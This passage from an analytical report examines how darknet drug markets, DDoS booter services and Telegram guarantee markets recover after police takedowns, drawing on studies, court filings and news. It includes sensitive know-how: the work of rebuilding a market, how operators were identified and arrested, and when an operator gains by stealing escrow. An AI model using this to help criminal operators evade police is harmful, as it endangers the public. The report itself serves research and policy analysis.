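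Visits are also an imperfect guide to attacks. Some booters sell capacity to customers whose software orders attacks directly, without anyone opening the website. One customer's software was still ordering attacks from a booter months after it closed. Curious or occasional visitors may also have stayed away while the heaviest users found another supplier, as heavy traders did after darknet markets closed. Or people may have switched to attack methods that don't need a booter. Vu and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

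### Fake booters run by the police

To prepare for customers of the closed sites looking elsewhere, the National Crime Agency (NCA) set up several websites that looked like working booters before the December seizures. Anyone who registered got a warning, and investigators kept their details. The agency announced this in March 2023 in *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites*, and promised to contact users in the UK and pass the details of users elsewhere to foreign police. It would not say how many sites it had. Alan Merrett, an NCA officer, said that people who wanted such services "can't be sure who is actually behind them".

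The fake sites drew 7,001 visits over two months, peaking at 1,234 on 30 December, about a third of the total for the seized and reopened booters that day. The average fake site had four times as many visits as the average seized and reopened one, but interest faded about a week after the peak. Most booter users never saw a fake site, so any wider effect had to come from hearing about one.

Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts by 714 members of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, and collected 34,438 messages from 52 Telegram channels run by booters. After the seizures, some forum members warned each other about the NCA's traps. One advised staying away from such sites completely but expected the criminals behind them to go on making money. Members also seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier, when they had mostly dismissed British police as unskilled. The belief that booters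 are legal had become much rarer.

This evidence is thin. Only a small number of posts expressed fear, and NCA officers had prompted much of the discussion by posting on the forum themselves. Hack Forums had also closed its booter section in 2016, so its members are no longer typical booter customers. The seized booters' Telegram channels better reflect how customers reacted. Messages there fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months, replies halved, and emoji reactions fell by more than two thirds. Customers did lose interest in the channels, but we can't tell from this whether they were afraid, had gone elsewhere or had grown bored.

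### Other reasons to stay away

After the seizure, users' bookmarks led to a police notice. Operators announced their new addresses on Telegram, so customers who did not follow their channels may never have learned that the sites were back. One major directory of booters closed voluntarily after December, which removed another way to find them.

Search engines are a less certain explanation. Vu and colleagues report that news of takedowns soon replaced booters in search results. They also traced at least 25 removal requests from the NCA to Google, but these date from April to August 2024. The reopened sites had lost their traffic more than a year earlier, so the requests cannot have caused the loss. New domains probably ranked poorly anyway, because search engines had no history for them.

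Many reopened booters also required customers to register again because the operators had erased the old records for safety. Some offered extra days on existing plans to make up for the interruption. These services cost only a few dollars, so a small inconvenience may be enough to make a customer go elsewhere.

When police seized a booter for a second time, almost none of the customers who had followed it to its second address moved to the third, though they had presumably learned where to look. This suggests that difficulty finding the site was not the only reason they stayed away. Fear would explain it, and so would fatigue with a service that kept disappearing.

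The loss of a fifth to a half cannot simply be applied to darknet markets, because they differ from booters in ways that could make their losses smaller or larger. A darknet market's users rely on forums and signed addresses rather than search engines, so it should lose less than a booter when its site address changes. But it has to win back sellers as well as buyers, and its buyers risk far more than a booter's customers because they must hand over a deposit and sometimes a postal address.

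### Crimenetwork, rebuilt by somebody else

Crimenetwork, a German-language market with many sellers, offers a closer comparison. The site, which traded in drugs, stolen data and forged documents, had been running since 2012 when German police closed it in December 2024 with Dutch help, according to heise online's *Underground marketplace*. Police arrested its administrator, and in March 2026 a court sentenced him to seven years and ten months in prison and ordered the confiscation of more than €10 million.

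Days after the takedown, another man allegedly reopened Crimenetwork on completely new infrastructure. The German federal police, the BKA, announced in May 2026 that they had closed this site too. Spanish police arrested the suspected operator, a 35-year-old German, at his home in Mallorca. *Crimenetwork returns after takedown, dismantled again by German authorities* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the BKA's statement, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Shut Relaunched Crimenetwork Dark Web Marketplace* adds figures for the original site.

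| | Original site | Rebuilt site |
|---|---|---|
| Time online | 2012 to December 2024 | December 2024 to May 2026 |
| Users | Over 100,000 | Over 22,000 |
| Sellers | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Money | Sales of at least 1,000 bitcoin and 20,000 monero, 2018 to 2024 | Revenue of over €3.6 million |

These totals do not show that all of the sellers and 22% of the users came back. The sellers on the new site may be different people. The user totals are presumably registered accounts, which the old site had accumulated over 12 years. Many of those accounts must have been abandoned long before the takedown, so 22,000 could be a much larger share of the people who were still active. The 22,000 could also include thousands of newcomers. The new site gained accounts faster than the old one, at about 15,500 a year compared with roughly 8,000.

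The money is harder to compare. Infosecurity Magazine puts the old site's sales at about $101 million, which values each bitcoin at nearly $97,000. That is close to the late-2024 price, but bitcoin was far cheaper during most of the years when people bought from the site. At an average of $30,000, which is only a guess, total sales would be about $34 million, or $400,000 a month. The new site's €3.6 million comes to about $250,000 a month over 17 months. If the €3.6 million is sales, the rebuilt market reached roughly 60% of the old one's monthly trade at the guessed bitcoin price, or about 20% at the late-2024 price.

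The €3.6 million may not be total sales, however. Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* describes it as income from commissions and sellers' fees. If it all came from commission, at the 5% rate common on darknet markets, sales would have been €72 million, and a site with 22,000 accounts would have sold several times as much per month as its much larger predecessor. Sellers also paid monthly fees for advertising and licences, which lowers that estimate, but the €3.6 million still makes more sense as total sales. The BKA's sentence, as Paganini quotes it, could mean either.

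Crimenetwork appears to have regained a substantial part of its business, probably more than the booters did. It did so under a new operator even though police had just arrested his predecessor, which gave users good reason to suspect a trap. The shared language may have helped, since German speakers had fewer alternatives than English speakers. The site's social side may have helped too. Moldovan police, who took part in the second operation, say in IGP's *Operațiune comună a INI și autorităților germane* that it was an encrypted forum as well as a market, so members would have had contacts there whom they wanted to find again.

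The name may have survived an earlier arrest. In May 2019 German police detained the administrator of a forum at crimenetwork.co and later raided its users across the country, according to the local news site Niederlausitz aktuell. If this was the same community, it had already changed leaders once.

The rebuilt site lasted 17 months, about as long as the average darknet market. Returning exposed its users to the police, who now hold their account and transaction records.

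### AlphaBay and the question of who holds the key

AlphaBay returned after a much longer break. Police closed it in July 2017, and its founder, Alexandre Cazes, died in custody in Thailand. In August 2021 someone calling himself DeSnake, the name of the original site's security administrator, opened a new AlphaBay and signed his announcement with DeSnake's old PGP key.

Some forum users suspected that the police were behind the second AlphaBay, and no signature could rule that out. Former customers had good reason to be careful. When the first AlphaBay closed in 2017, many of them moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. The second AlphaBay still attracted new users. It became one of the larger English-language markets during 2022 and went offline in early 2023.

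The growth of the relaunched AlphaBay is weak evidence about whether its original customers returned. Over four years, they had probably used several other markets, and many had probably stopped buying. The relaunch does suggest that a known name and a valid key can still attract users after years of silence, even when some suspect a trap.

### BreachForums and its competing successors

BreachForums, where criminals trade stolen data, has reopened so often that its users now have to choose between several sites claiming the name. It appeared in 2022, after police closed a similar forum, RaidForums. The FBI arrested its owner in March 2023. The remaining administrator, known as Baphomet, planned to keep the forum running but closed it because he believed police had access to the owner's computer. He opened a new version that June. The FBI seized it in May 2024, and it was back within weeks.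 In August 2025, a message in the name of ShinyHunters, a hacking group that had helped run the forum, warned users that it had become a police trap.

In this case the forum's own administrators raised the alarm about police control. They knew more than ordinary users did, but they also had reasons to make the claim. Saying that a site belongs to the police is an effective way to damage a competitor, and outsiders can't easily disprove it.

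The competition has since turned into open attacks. Frank (2026), in *BreachForums gehackt*, reports that on 2 December 2026 the administrator of a forum called Breached announced that he had hacked a rival BreachForums site and taken its source code and database. The administrator regards Breached as the legitimate successor and the other site as a clone, and he told users not to trust imitations. However, there may have been no hack. Paganini (2026), in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, passes on a claim that somebody copied the database on 11 August, when a new administrator was taking over.

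The leak contains about 711,000 email addresses, but not all of them belong to members, so the total doesn't show how successful the relaunch was. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, explains in *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* (2026) that the addresses include those of people whose details appeared in posts and private messages. On a forum that trades in stolen data, such people could account for most of the addresses.

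Users also have trouble telling who is speaking. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Cyble into several groups using the ShinyHunters name. One member, known as Rey, was in custody in Jordan by late September 2026, and police were using his access. An impostor soon began posing as Rey on Telegram. Another persona that Cyble considers an impostor had run revivals of BreachForums. Former users of the forum could thus have been dealing with police or an impostor.

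Some communities don't reassemble at all. Gibson (2026), in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises*, reports that Russian-speaking criminals have struggled to replace the relationships they built around the forums XSS and RAMP, even though activity keeps moving to other sites.

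## What technical work does reopening a market take?

Crimenetwork reopened within days of its takedown. Empire Market, which two men started from nothing, took about six months to open. The speed seems to depend a good deal on what the operators already have. To open, they need shop software and a way to handle payments. After opening, they also have to keep servers running, withstand denial-of-service attacks, keep out hackers and police, and settle users' complaints. Only some of these jobs involve much programming.

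### Building the shop

Empire's founders, Raheim Hamilton and Thomas Pavey, sold counterfeit money on AlphaBay until police closed it in July 2017, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with Hamilton. The next month they agreed to build their own market, which opened around 1 February 2018. They modelled it on AlphaBay, and Hamilton had it advertised as an AlphaBay "clone". Anyone with an account could see how AlphaBay worked, so they didn't need its code. Hamilton, then about 21, and Pavey designed the site, dealt with technical problems and ran the advertising themselves. The only employees mentioned in the agreement are moderators.

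Kingdom Market took about as long, six to nine months. In an interview cited in FBI agent David Ogurek's *Affidavit* (2023), its administrators said they had begun work in the summer of 2020. The site opened in March 2021. The founders of either market may have worked part-time or spent some of those months on other preparations, so the programming alone probably took less time.

Empire's long preparation did not delay the recovery in total sales, which took less than a month after AlphaBay and Hansa closed. Buyers had therefore found other sites about half a year before Empire opened.

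A market can also run with very little shop software. *A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces* reports that buyers on The Majestic Garden found sellers through forum threads, and that Cave Tor gave buyers only a seller's contact details so they could arrange the purchase privately. Televend took orders through automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram, and used its website mainly for reviews and seller profiles.

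### Code that was already free or for sale

People could often copy or buy a finished site before AI coding assistants existed. Utopia reused Black Market Reloaded's code, and a booter operator who gave up after the seizures offered his source code for sale. Collier, Clayton and colleagues write in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that ready-made toolkits and guides often let people with minimal technical skill run an underground forum. They held eleven interviews with people who ran booters and searched an archive of posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels.

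One of their cases is Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, which appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After somebody leaked its source code, the program itself was no longer worth selling, so sellers began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for customers, who no longer needed any skill. The free code brought in more users, but they still had to pay for upkeep. Zeus is an imperfect guide to markets, because a thief can use it without first persuading thousands of buyers and sellers to join.

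Booters share equipment as well as code. Many newer ones resell the attack capacity of larger services, and one operator said 70% of his capacity came from other sites. A former operator said creating a booter was easy but "providing the power to run it is the tricky part".

### Handling the money

The payment system is the biggest difference between a darknet market and an ordinary web shop. It has to match deposits to users, hold money in escrow, release it on time and deduct the market's fees, often in several cryptocurrencies. At the end of 2023, Ogurek found that Kingdom charged 1% on deposits, 3% on withdrawals and €0.30 per transaction, or a little over €4 on a €100 order. Sellers also paid €500 to join.

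A mistake in this code can cost users their money, and a market that holds users' deposits attracts thieves. The theft at Silk Road 2.0 in February 2014 depressed its sales for about two months, but the site survived. Multisignature escrow reduces the danger because the market never has sole control of a payment. Georgoulias and colleagues also describe AlphaGuard, a feature of the second AlphaBay that was meant to let users recover their balances from a separate address after a seizure. It would have reduced users' losses in a takedown if police had not reached the money first.

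Careful programming can make a site safer to use, but it cannot stop an exit scam on a market where the operators hold the keys to users' funds.

### Keeping the site online

Many hosting companies will not knowingly host an illegal site, so operators must find one that will and move if that company later refuses. The largest booters rent dozens of servers, which their operators have to configure, secure and replace. According to Collier and colleagues, few competent people are willing to do this work, and a booter can quickly lose its reputation when its server manager quits.

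Moving usually takes days. One booter operator, whose host had left him with "more downtime than uptime", promised customers new servers within 24 to 48 hours and extra time on their plans. The seized booters and Crimenetwork came back about as quickly.

Denial-of-service attacks are a more persistent problem. Sites on Tor are especially vulnerable to them, and they sometimes come from rival markets. Most of the sites that Georgoulias and colleagues visited held each visitor in a queue for a few seconds and then set a puzzle to keep out automated traffic. On some, visitors had to read the time from a clock face within one minute. On others, they had to spot a broken ring or the misplaced pieces of a photograph.

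A market that goes offline can lose users as well as sales. OMG, for instance, lost its users to rivals after an attack. Users can't tell an attack from an exit scam, and Abacus's operators blamed an attack shortly before the site vanished. Collier and colleagues found that a rush of new users can also send people to competitors, because it overwhelms the staff and causes outages and complaints. The market that gains the most users from a rival's closure is therefore at some risk of losing them.

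### Break-ins and arrests

Hackers have forced some markets to close and caused others, such as Blacksprut in late 2022, to lose their lead. Better code can prevent many break-ins, but it does less to prevent arrests, which can end a market at once.

Kingdom's software had little to do with its fall. US investigators began looking at the site in May 2022. According to Ogurek, they traced payments from Kingdom to cryptocurrency accounts in the name of Alan Bill, a Slovak. The same internet address had been used for a Kingdom account on Reddit, Bill's email and his application to travel to the United States. His online storage held recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, and his email account held a video of somebody using Kingdom's administration pages. Police arrested him at Newark airport on 15 December 2023. The Record's *Kingdom Market administrator given 16-year sentence* reports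 that German police then seized the servers.

Paying for outside help added to the evidence. Investigators had private messages in which a Kingdom administrator discussed paying for graphic design, and they connected Bill to the wallet used for the payment.

Empire's founders lasted longer but did not escape either. Hamilton used services that mix many people's coins to hide the source of his earnings. He still agreed to forfeit about 1,230 bitcoin, and a judge in Chicago sentenced him to 40 years in prison in October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

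### Moderators, pay and boredom

Empire handled about four million transactions in 31 months, or some 4,300 a day. Hamilton hired and managed around five moderators to settle disputes and sometimes settled them himself. If one order in a hundred led to a dispute, which is only a guess, each moderator had to read both sides' accounts and choose whom to believe in eight or nine cases a day.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2024) says that the founders paid the moderators out of the market's commissions. Collier and colleagues report that low-level staff on underground forums and markets work for nothing or for small sums, often around $20 a month, or make money by promoting favoured members. Moderators who rule on drug sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars may well earn more.

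Founders can earn far more. Pavey agreed to forfeit about 1,584 bitcoin, along with gold bars, cars and five properties. The bitcoin forfeited by the two men comes to roughly 2,800, worth about $33 million when Empire closed in August 2020, although some of it may be deposits they kept when they disappeared. People who expect to earn that much could afford to hire a programmer, but finding one who would neither steal from them nor talk to the police was probably harder.

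Bill's earnings are less clear. Ogurek valued only one payment from Kingdom, at about $4,590 in bitcoin. He also found €189,000 in unexplained deposits to Bill's bank accounts between November 2021 and April 2023, many in cash, or about €10,500 a month. Bill admitted providing or procuring web administration, helping to set up the market's forum pages and discussing some transactions with others. He played down his role at sentencing, but the judge found that he was a leader or organiser, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

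Most of the daily work is dull. Collier and colleagues argue that people who maintain criminal services do much the same job as legitimate system administrators, with little of the prestige that hackers value. One booter operator liked being able to smoke cannabis while the site earned money. Another lost all motivation after almost a year and left. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a later summary on the research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system. The interviews covered booters, whose operators earn much less than Empire's did, so boredom may be less likely to close large markets.

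Much of this work stayed manual because many operators could buy technology but lacked the skill to automate their own routine with it. The routine also kept changing, because the hosting companies and payment services they depended on kept shutting them out.

### Telegram markets with little software of their own

If programming were the main obstacle to recovery, markets that need very little of it should recover most easily. The Chinese-language guarantee markets on Telegram come close to a test of this, because Telegram supplies the accounts, messaging and servers. Sellers advertise in Telegram channels, and the market's operator vouches for them and holds payments until both sides are satisfied. The sellers mostly serve online fraudsters, offering, for example, money laundering and stolen personal data.

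*US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Xinbi Guarantee has processed at least $24 billion since 2022, according to the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. Elliptic ranks it as the second-largest illicit online market in history. Xinbi's total is far more than the $2.6 billion or so that went to all darknet markets and drug sellers in 2025, although launderers move large sums and the same money may pass through a guarantee market more than once.

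In May 2025, Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to Huione Guarantee, a market later renamed Haowang. The US Treasury had already begun to cut Huione's parent company off from the financial system. Huione announced that the market was closing, but RUSI, a British security think tank, calls the result closer to a rebranding. Huione encouraged its sellers to move to another market, Tudou Guarantee. Like many darknet sellers, Huione had prepared a replacement in advance. It had bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026).

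Sources disagree on how much of the trade followed this plan. RUSI says Tudou handled a further $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026. But TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes a fall of more than 70% at Tudou, while Xinbi's inflows nearly doubled to $8.9 billion by late 2025. Their figures may cover different periods. Either way, the trade went to markets that already existed. TRM Labs considers Xinbi unaffected by Telegram's bans, whereas Tom Robinson of Elliptic told The Hacker News that it had recovered and grown after them, which implies at least a brief setback.

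Tudou's closure had little to do with technology. On 6 January 2026, Cambodian and Chinese authorities arrested Chen Zhi, chairman of Prince Group, which Britain and the United States had sanctioned over forced labour in Cambodian scam compounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Elliptic then saw a sudden drop in activity in Tudou's main wallets and linked it to the sanctions and the arrest. Security Affairs' *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions* reports that Elliptic did not expect the gap Tudou left to last. Robinson counted about as many guarantee markets operating as before.

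In September 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Xinbi, a court authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels, and investigators took $52.8 million from 52 wallets, about 0.2% of the money Elliptic had traced through the market. Xinbi's main channel went offline, but TRM Labs had seen it speed up its preparations on other platforms as early as January. Sellers also had alternatives. The phishing and money laundering business described in Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) was advertising on both Xinbi and a smaller rival, Dabai. The figures on where trade moved all predate this seizure, so it is unclear from them whether it did more lasting damage than the earlier bans.

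Markets that use Telegram's software depend on a company that never meant to host them and can delete thousands of channels at once. When a channel is deleted, its operator also loses the list of subscribers. Collier and colleagues described the same problem among smaller groups years earlier. When a platform bans these groups, administrators must rebuild their channels and make sure that members join the right one and not a scammer's copy.

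### Which tasks held markets up

| Work | Documented trouble | How much of it is coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop software | Empire and Kingdom took six to nine months to open | Nearly all |
| Payments | A theft cut Silk Road 2.0's sales for about two months | Much of it |
| Servers | Moves usually took hours or days | Little |
| Denial-of-service attacks | OMG lost its users to two rivals | Some |
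| Break-ins | Blacksprut lost its lead, and some other markets closed | Much of it |
| Staying unidentified | Kingdom closed after Bill's arrest | Little |
| Disputes and administration | Black Market Reloaded's owner couldn't manage a rush of new users | Little, so far |

Of the jobs involved in reopening a market, only writing the shop software took months before a site could open. It is also the job AI coding assistants can speed up most. Writing the software delays operators who start from nothing, but those who have a surviving copy of the code or settle for selling on Telegram can skip most of the work.

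The other serious bottlenecks appear after a market opens. Attacks and break-ins are partly coding problems, so better tools might help a small team keep a site running longer. Arrests, however, mostly result from how operators handle their money and personal accounts. Moderation and server management depend on people willing to keep doing tedious work, but some of that work was done by hand only because nobody on the team could write scripts for it. AI coding tools could help automate those tasks even where they would not help the market open sooner.

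## How do markets earn trust, and can it move to a new site?

A buyer on a darknet market can't turn to a court or bank if a deal goes wrong. Before ordering, the buyer needs some confidence that the seller will post the goods, that the operator won't disappear with the money the site holds, and that the police aren't running the site. Moeller (2023), in *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs*, takes a similar list from research on Silk Road, whose users had to trust the site to handle trades, protect them from police surveillance and not defraud them.

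Users can check a seller's public track record, but they can only estimate an operator's incentives. Police who run a site do their best to hide it.

### Reviews and escrow

Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues explain the basic problem in *Breaking the Ice* with an example based on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose sellers offer sets of stolen card details. A fresh set is worth £4,000 to the seller and £5,000 to the buyer. A stale set, in which most cards no longer work, is worth £1,500 to the seller and £3,000 to the buyer. Four sets in ten are fresh, and buyers can't tell which. An average set is worth £3,800 to them, so they won't pay the £4,000 that the owner of a fresh set wants. Owners of fresh sets stop offering them, buyers realise that only stale ones are left, and the price settles between £1,500 and £3,000. No fresh sets are sold, even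 though a sale at £4,500 would benefit both sides.

Reviews help build trust because they give a seller something to lose. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) studied prices on Silk Road and found that sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster than those with poor ratings or none, according to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute.

Ratings don't distinguish well between sellers, though. In one study that Moeller reviews, 96% of feedback messages gave the full five stars. Some buyers may be afraid to complain because the seller has their address. Some sellers post reviews of themselves from second accounts or give free samples in return for praise. Since anything below the maximum stands out, a new seller who gets a bad review may find it easier to start again under another name than to repair the old one's reputation.

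Buyers rely heavily on their own experience. According to Moeller, they rarely buy outside a circle of one to three established sellers, and fewer than 0.5% of purchases in one study were from a seller with whom the buyer had reported a bad experience. Taking down the server cannot delete this trust, because it is in the buyers' memories.

Escrow covers orders for which neither reviews nor memory is enough, but it is imperfect. A buyer can falsely claim that nothing came, and an honest buyer can't tell a parcel seized by customs from one the seller never sent. Hutchings points out in *Would you trust a cybercriminal?* that escrow may just move the risk to whoever runs the service.

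### Trading without a record

Nobody wants to trade with a new user who has no reputation, but the user can earn one only by trading. Researchers call this the cold start problem. The best evidence on how people get past it comes from Hack Forums, whose administrators introduced a system of written contracts in June 2018 and made it compulsory the following March. One member proposes a deal, the other accepts or refuses, and both mark it complete when they have done their part. The forum can punish cheats but does not refund their victims.

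*Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues) examined nearly 190,000 of these contracts from the first two years. Most newcomers began with small currency exchanges, such as PayPal money for Bitcoin, and moved to bigger ones as others came to trust them. Members completed about 70% of the exchange contracts but only 33% of the sales contracts. Exchanges are probably an easier way to earn trust because both sides can immediately see whether the money has arrived.

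Marjanov and colleagues studied another way to earn trust, trading in the open. A contract on Hack Forums is private unless the person proposing it makes it public, which lets others read what each side has promised. The study covered 343,921 contracts from June 2018 to November 2022, about 5% of them public. Members completed 49.5% of the public contracts and 40.2% of the private ones. They used public contracts mostly when they started trading, and many switched to private ones with their second deal. Public contracts were also most common when the market was new and few members had a record. They made up over 20% of contracts at first and about 5% a few months later.

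Established sellers turned down, cancelled or ignored 27.7% of the public contracts that buyers proposed, compared with 11.5% of the private ones. They already had a track record, and a public contract would have shown police and rivals what they sold.

It is less clear that openness itself made deals succeed. After the researchers controlled for how many contracts each side had already made, public contracts were no more likely to be completed than private ones. The study therefore gives better evidence about who trades publicly, and when, than about whether doing so works. It also covers only one forum, Hack Forums, where much of the trade is in currency and online accounts, so the stakes are lower than on a drug market. Because the forum hides public contracts after six months, the team had to estimate which of roughly 120,000 contracts had once been public.

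### How sellers prove who they are

A seller who moves to another market can register the same username, but so can an impostor who gets there first. A PGP signature lets buyers tell the two apart. While the old market was open, the seller's page displayed a public key, and customers or forum members kept copies. On the new site, the seller signs a message with the private key, and anyone with a copy of the old public key can check the signature.

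After police closed Silk Road in 2013, buyers checked sellers' PGP keys to confirm that they were dealing with the same people, according to *Online Black-Markets*, a study of how the markets adapted. Sellers also created many more keys after the closure. Soska and Christin found that about 66% of Silk Road's sellers used PGP, and that the share on other markets had reached around 90% by 2015. When Archetyp closed, its sellers posted signed proofs within hours.

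The proof shows only that whoever wrote the message controls the old key, which a seller could have sold, shared or lost to the police. It also doesn't transfer the seller's reviews, which were on the closed site. Some markets try to fill this gap by showing a seller's history on other markets. Evolution's seller pages had a field for sales elsewhere, some of them "verified" and some only reported by the seller, according to *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014-2015)* (2023).

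### Does a good name still count on the next market?

Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, followed sellers across three markets, Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay. They linked accounts through Grams, a search engine for darknet markets, and their data covered more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million feedback messages over three years. Sellers with many sales and good ratings were the most likely to move and keep their identity. After moving, their history gave them an advantage over sellers who were new to the trade. The researchers suggest that this helps the drug trade recover quickly after shutdowns and concentrates sales among a few sellers.

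Eschenbaum and Liebert's *Dealing with Uncertainty* measures what moving to a new market costs sellers. In mid-March 2015, Evolution's operators disappeared with an estimated $34 million. Sellers who moved to Agora, the only other large market, had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert matched sellers across the two markets by name and PGP key. The sellers who moved had been among the best rated on Evolution, but a month later most were near the bottom of Agora's ratings. They gradually cut their prices, by up to 9% after seven to nine weeks. Their prices were back to normal by week 13, about the time a new seller needs to build a high rating. The average loss of revenue was $4,800.

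The two studies seem to disagree about whether reputation moves because they make different comparisons. Norbutas and colleagues compared beginners with sellers who had moved, while Eschenbaum and Liebert compared sellers before and after they moved. A known seller can do better than a beginner and still earn less than before. In both studies, the sellers who moved were the most successful, so some of their advantage may have come from skill, stock or loyal customers.

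Imported ratings may matter only for a short time. *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (Corten, Kas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on legal platforms for small online jobs. It found that ratings from elsewhere may increase trust only if they concern the same kind of work and the person has no ratings yet on the new platform. That would fit Agora, where local reviews had taken over after three months.

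Only about 10% of Evolution's sellers appeared on Agora, close to the 8% of single-market sellers whom Décary-Hétu and Giommoni saw again after Operation Onymous. After AlphaBay and Hansa closed in 2017, about 60% of the sellers who newly registered on Dream Market's forum kept an earlier identity. Two thirds of those, or 40% of the total, kept exactly the same name and key, which suggests that most sellers who reappear want to be recognised. The 10% and 60% figures are compatible because the first is a share of everyone who had sold on the closed market and the second is a share of those who arrived at the next one.

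The Dream Market figures come from earlier research that Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021) cite in *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'*. They used keys to trace the careers of 2,925 sellers through the markets of 2011 to 2015. About 80% failed, lasting four months on average with very few sales. Fifty sellers, or about 2%, traded for years across several markets and took at least $50.8 million, 31% of revenue. A seller who changed keys would appear as two short careers, so the failure rate may be somewhat overstated. Even so, a good part of the trade depends on a small group of sellers with reputations worth moving.

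Keeping the same identity across markets makes these sellers easier for police to find. Police have limited staff and concentrate on the biggest sellers, and investigators can follow a seller's key from market to market just as customers can. A seller who changes names at each move is safer but has to start from nothing each time.

### Does reputation decide everything?

In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) tested how much ratings explain sellers' sales and how long sellers stay active. They studied eight markets from 2011 to 2023, from Silk Road to Nemesis. They estimated sales from buyers' reviews and counted a seller as gone after the last reviewed sale.

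Better-rated sellers lasted longer on seven of the eight markets. Among sellers in the same income group, one extra point of average feedback on a five-point scale went with a 33% to 64% lower risk of disappearing in any given week. On the eighth market, Pandora, the result could have been chance. Nearly every review gives five stars, so a full point is a big difference.

Feedback poorly predicted which sellers would leave soon. Each week the two researchers selected the lowest-rated fifth of sellers, and on most markets this group left only slightly sooner than a random sample. A model that also used sales and listings was better at identifying sellers who were about to leave.

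Cuevas and Christin also report that imported feedback helps explain how long sellers last, but their evidence is indirect. On five markets, sellers whose usernames also appeared on another market, at the time or earlier, had a 32% to 41% lower risk of disappearing. On Pandora and Nemesis there was no clear difference, and Silk Road had no predecessor to compare. A username on another market may bring good reviews with it, but it also indicates experience, suppliers and regular customers, and the test can't separate the effect of reviews from these other advantages.

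The researchers trained a model to predict which revenue quartile a seller would end up in. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On most markets, the model's accuracy passed 60% by the time 40% of the market's life had passed. The researchers then removed one type of information at a time and tested the model on a market it had not seen. Its accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points without the sellers' revenue to date, and by less than one point without the feedback information. The sellers who ended up earning the most were usually those who sold a lot early on.

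That is strong evidence against the idea that star ratings decide who succeeds, but weaker evidence against reputation in a wider sense. When the researchers removed both revenue and feedback, accuracy fell by 27 points, 11 more than when they removed revenue alone, so feedback does contain useful information that overlaps with sales. Some overlap is expected because the feedback information included the number of reviews, which the researchers had used to estimate revenue. Buyers can also see how much a seller has sold, and a long list of sales is harder to fake than a high average rating. Cuevas and Christin think early sales may predict later ones partly for this reason, and partly because supplying drugs on a large scale is difficult and only some sellers can do it.

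Research on prices is just as mixed. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review in which about 41% of the studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. Some studies suggest that ratings matter most to first-time buyers. The paper's own analysis of 10,465 trading relationships on Silk Road 3.1, a later market that reused the Silk Road name, found that ratings raised prices more for drugs without a manufacturer's brand than for prescription drugs. Buyers can recognise a branded pill from a photograph but have to rely on the seller's description of a powder.

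After a takedown, a seller's stock and customers probably matter more than the lost ratings. Sellers with both can afford to discount for three months while new reviews come in.

### When does an operator steal?

An operator who holds users' money has to choose each week between running the site and robbing it. Let c be the commission rate, V the value of trade each week, and E the money in escrow. Let q be the chance, each week, that the police or something else outside the operator's control closes the site. An honest operator earns cV a week. A site that has a 2% chance of closing each week will last 50 weeks on average, and in general the average is 1/q weeks. Staying honest should therefore earn cV/q in total, while stealing earns E once. Honesty pays as long as

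cV/q > E

Take an invented market that charges 5% on $1 million of trade a week and holds $2 million in escrow.

| Weekly chance of closure | Average time left | Commission still to come | Money in escrow | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 weeks | $2.5 million | $2 million | Staying |
| 2.5% | 40 weeks | $2 million | $2 million | No difference |
| 3% | 33 weeks | $1.67 million | $2 million | Leaving |

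The operator in this example would start stealing, without becoming any greedier, if they came to believe that the weekly risk had risen from 2% to 3%, as they might after police seize a rival market.

The same rule holds for an operator who could also wait and steal next week. One more honest week earns $50,000. If a police closure would also cost the operator the $2 million in escrow, a 2% risk of closure that week means an expected loss of $40,000, so waiting is still worthwhile. At a 3% risk, the expected loss is $60,000, and the operator does better on average by stealing now.

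A market's size does not by itself change the operator's incentive to steal escrow, because if trade and escrow both double, so does commission. The incentive depends on how many weeks of trade the site holds. At a 5% commission, an operator needs 20 weeks to earn the value of one week's trade. A market that releases payments after 14 days holds up to two weeks of trade, or 40 weeks' commission. One that waits 45 days may hold more than six weeks of trade, which would take about 129 weeks to earn, longer than most markets last. Longer escrow gives buyers more time to complain about a seller, but it also increases the amount the operator can steal.

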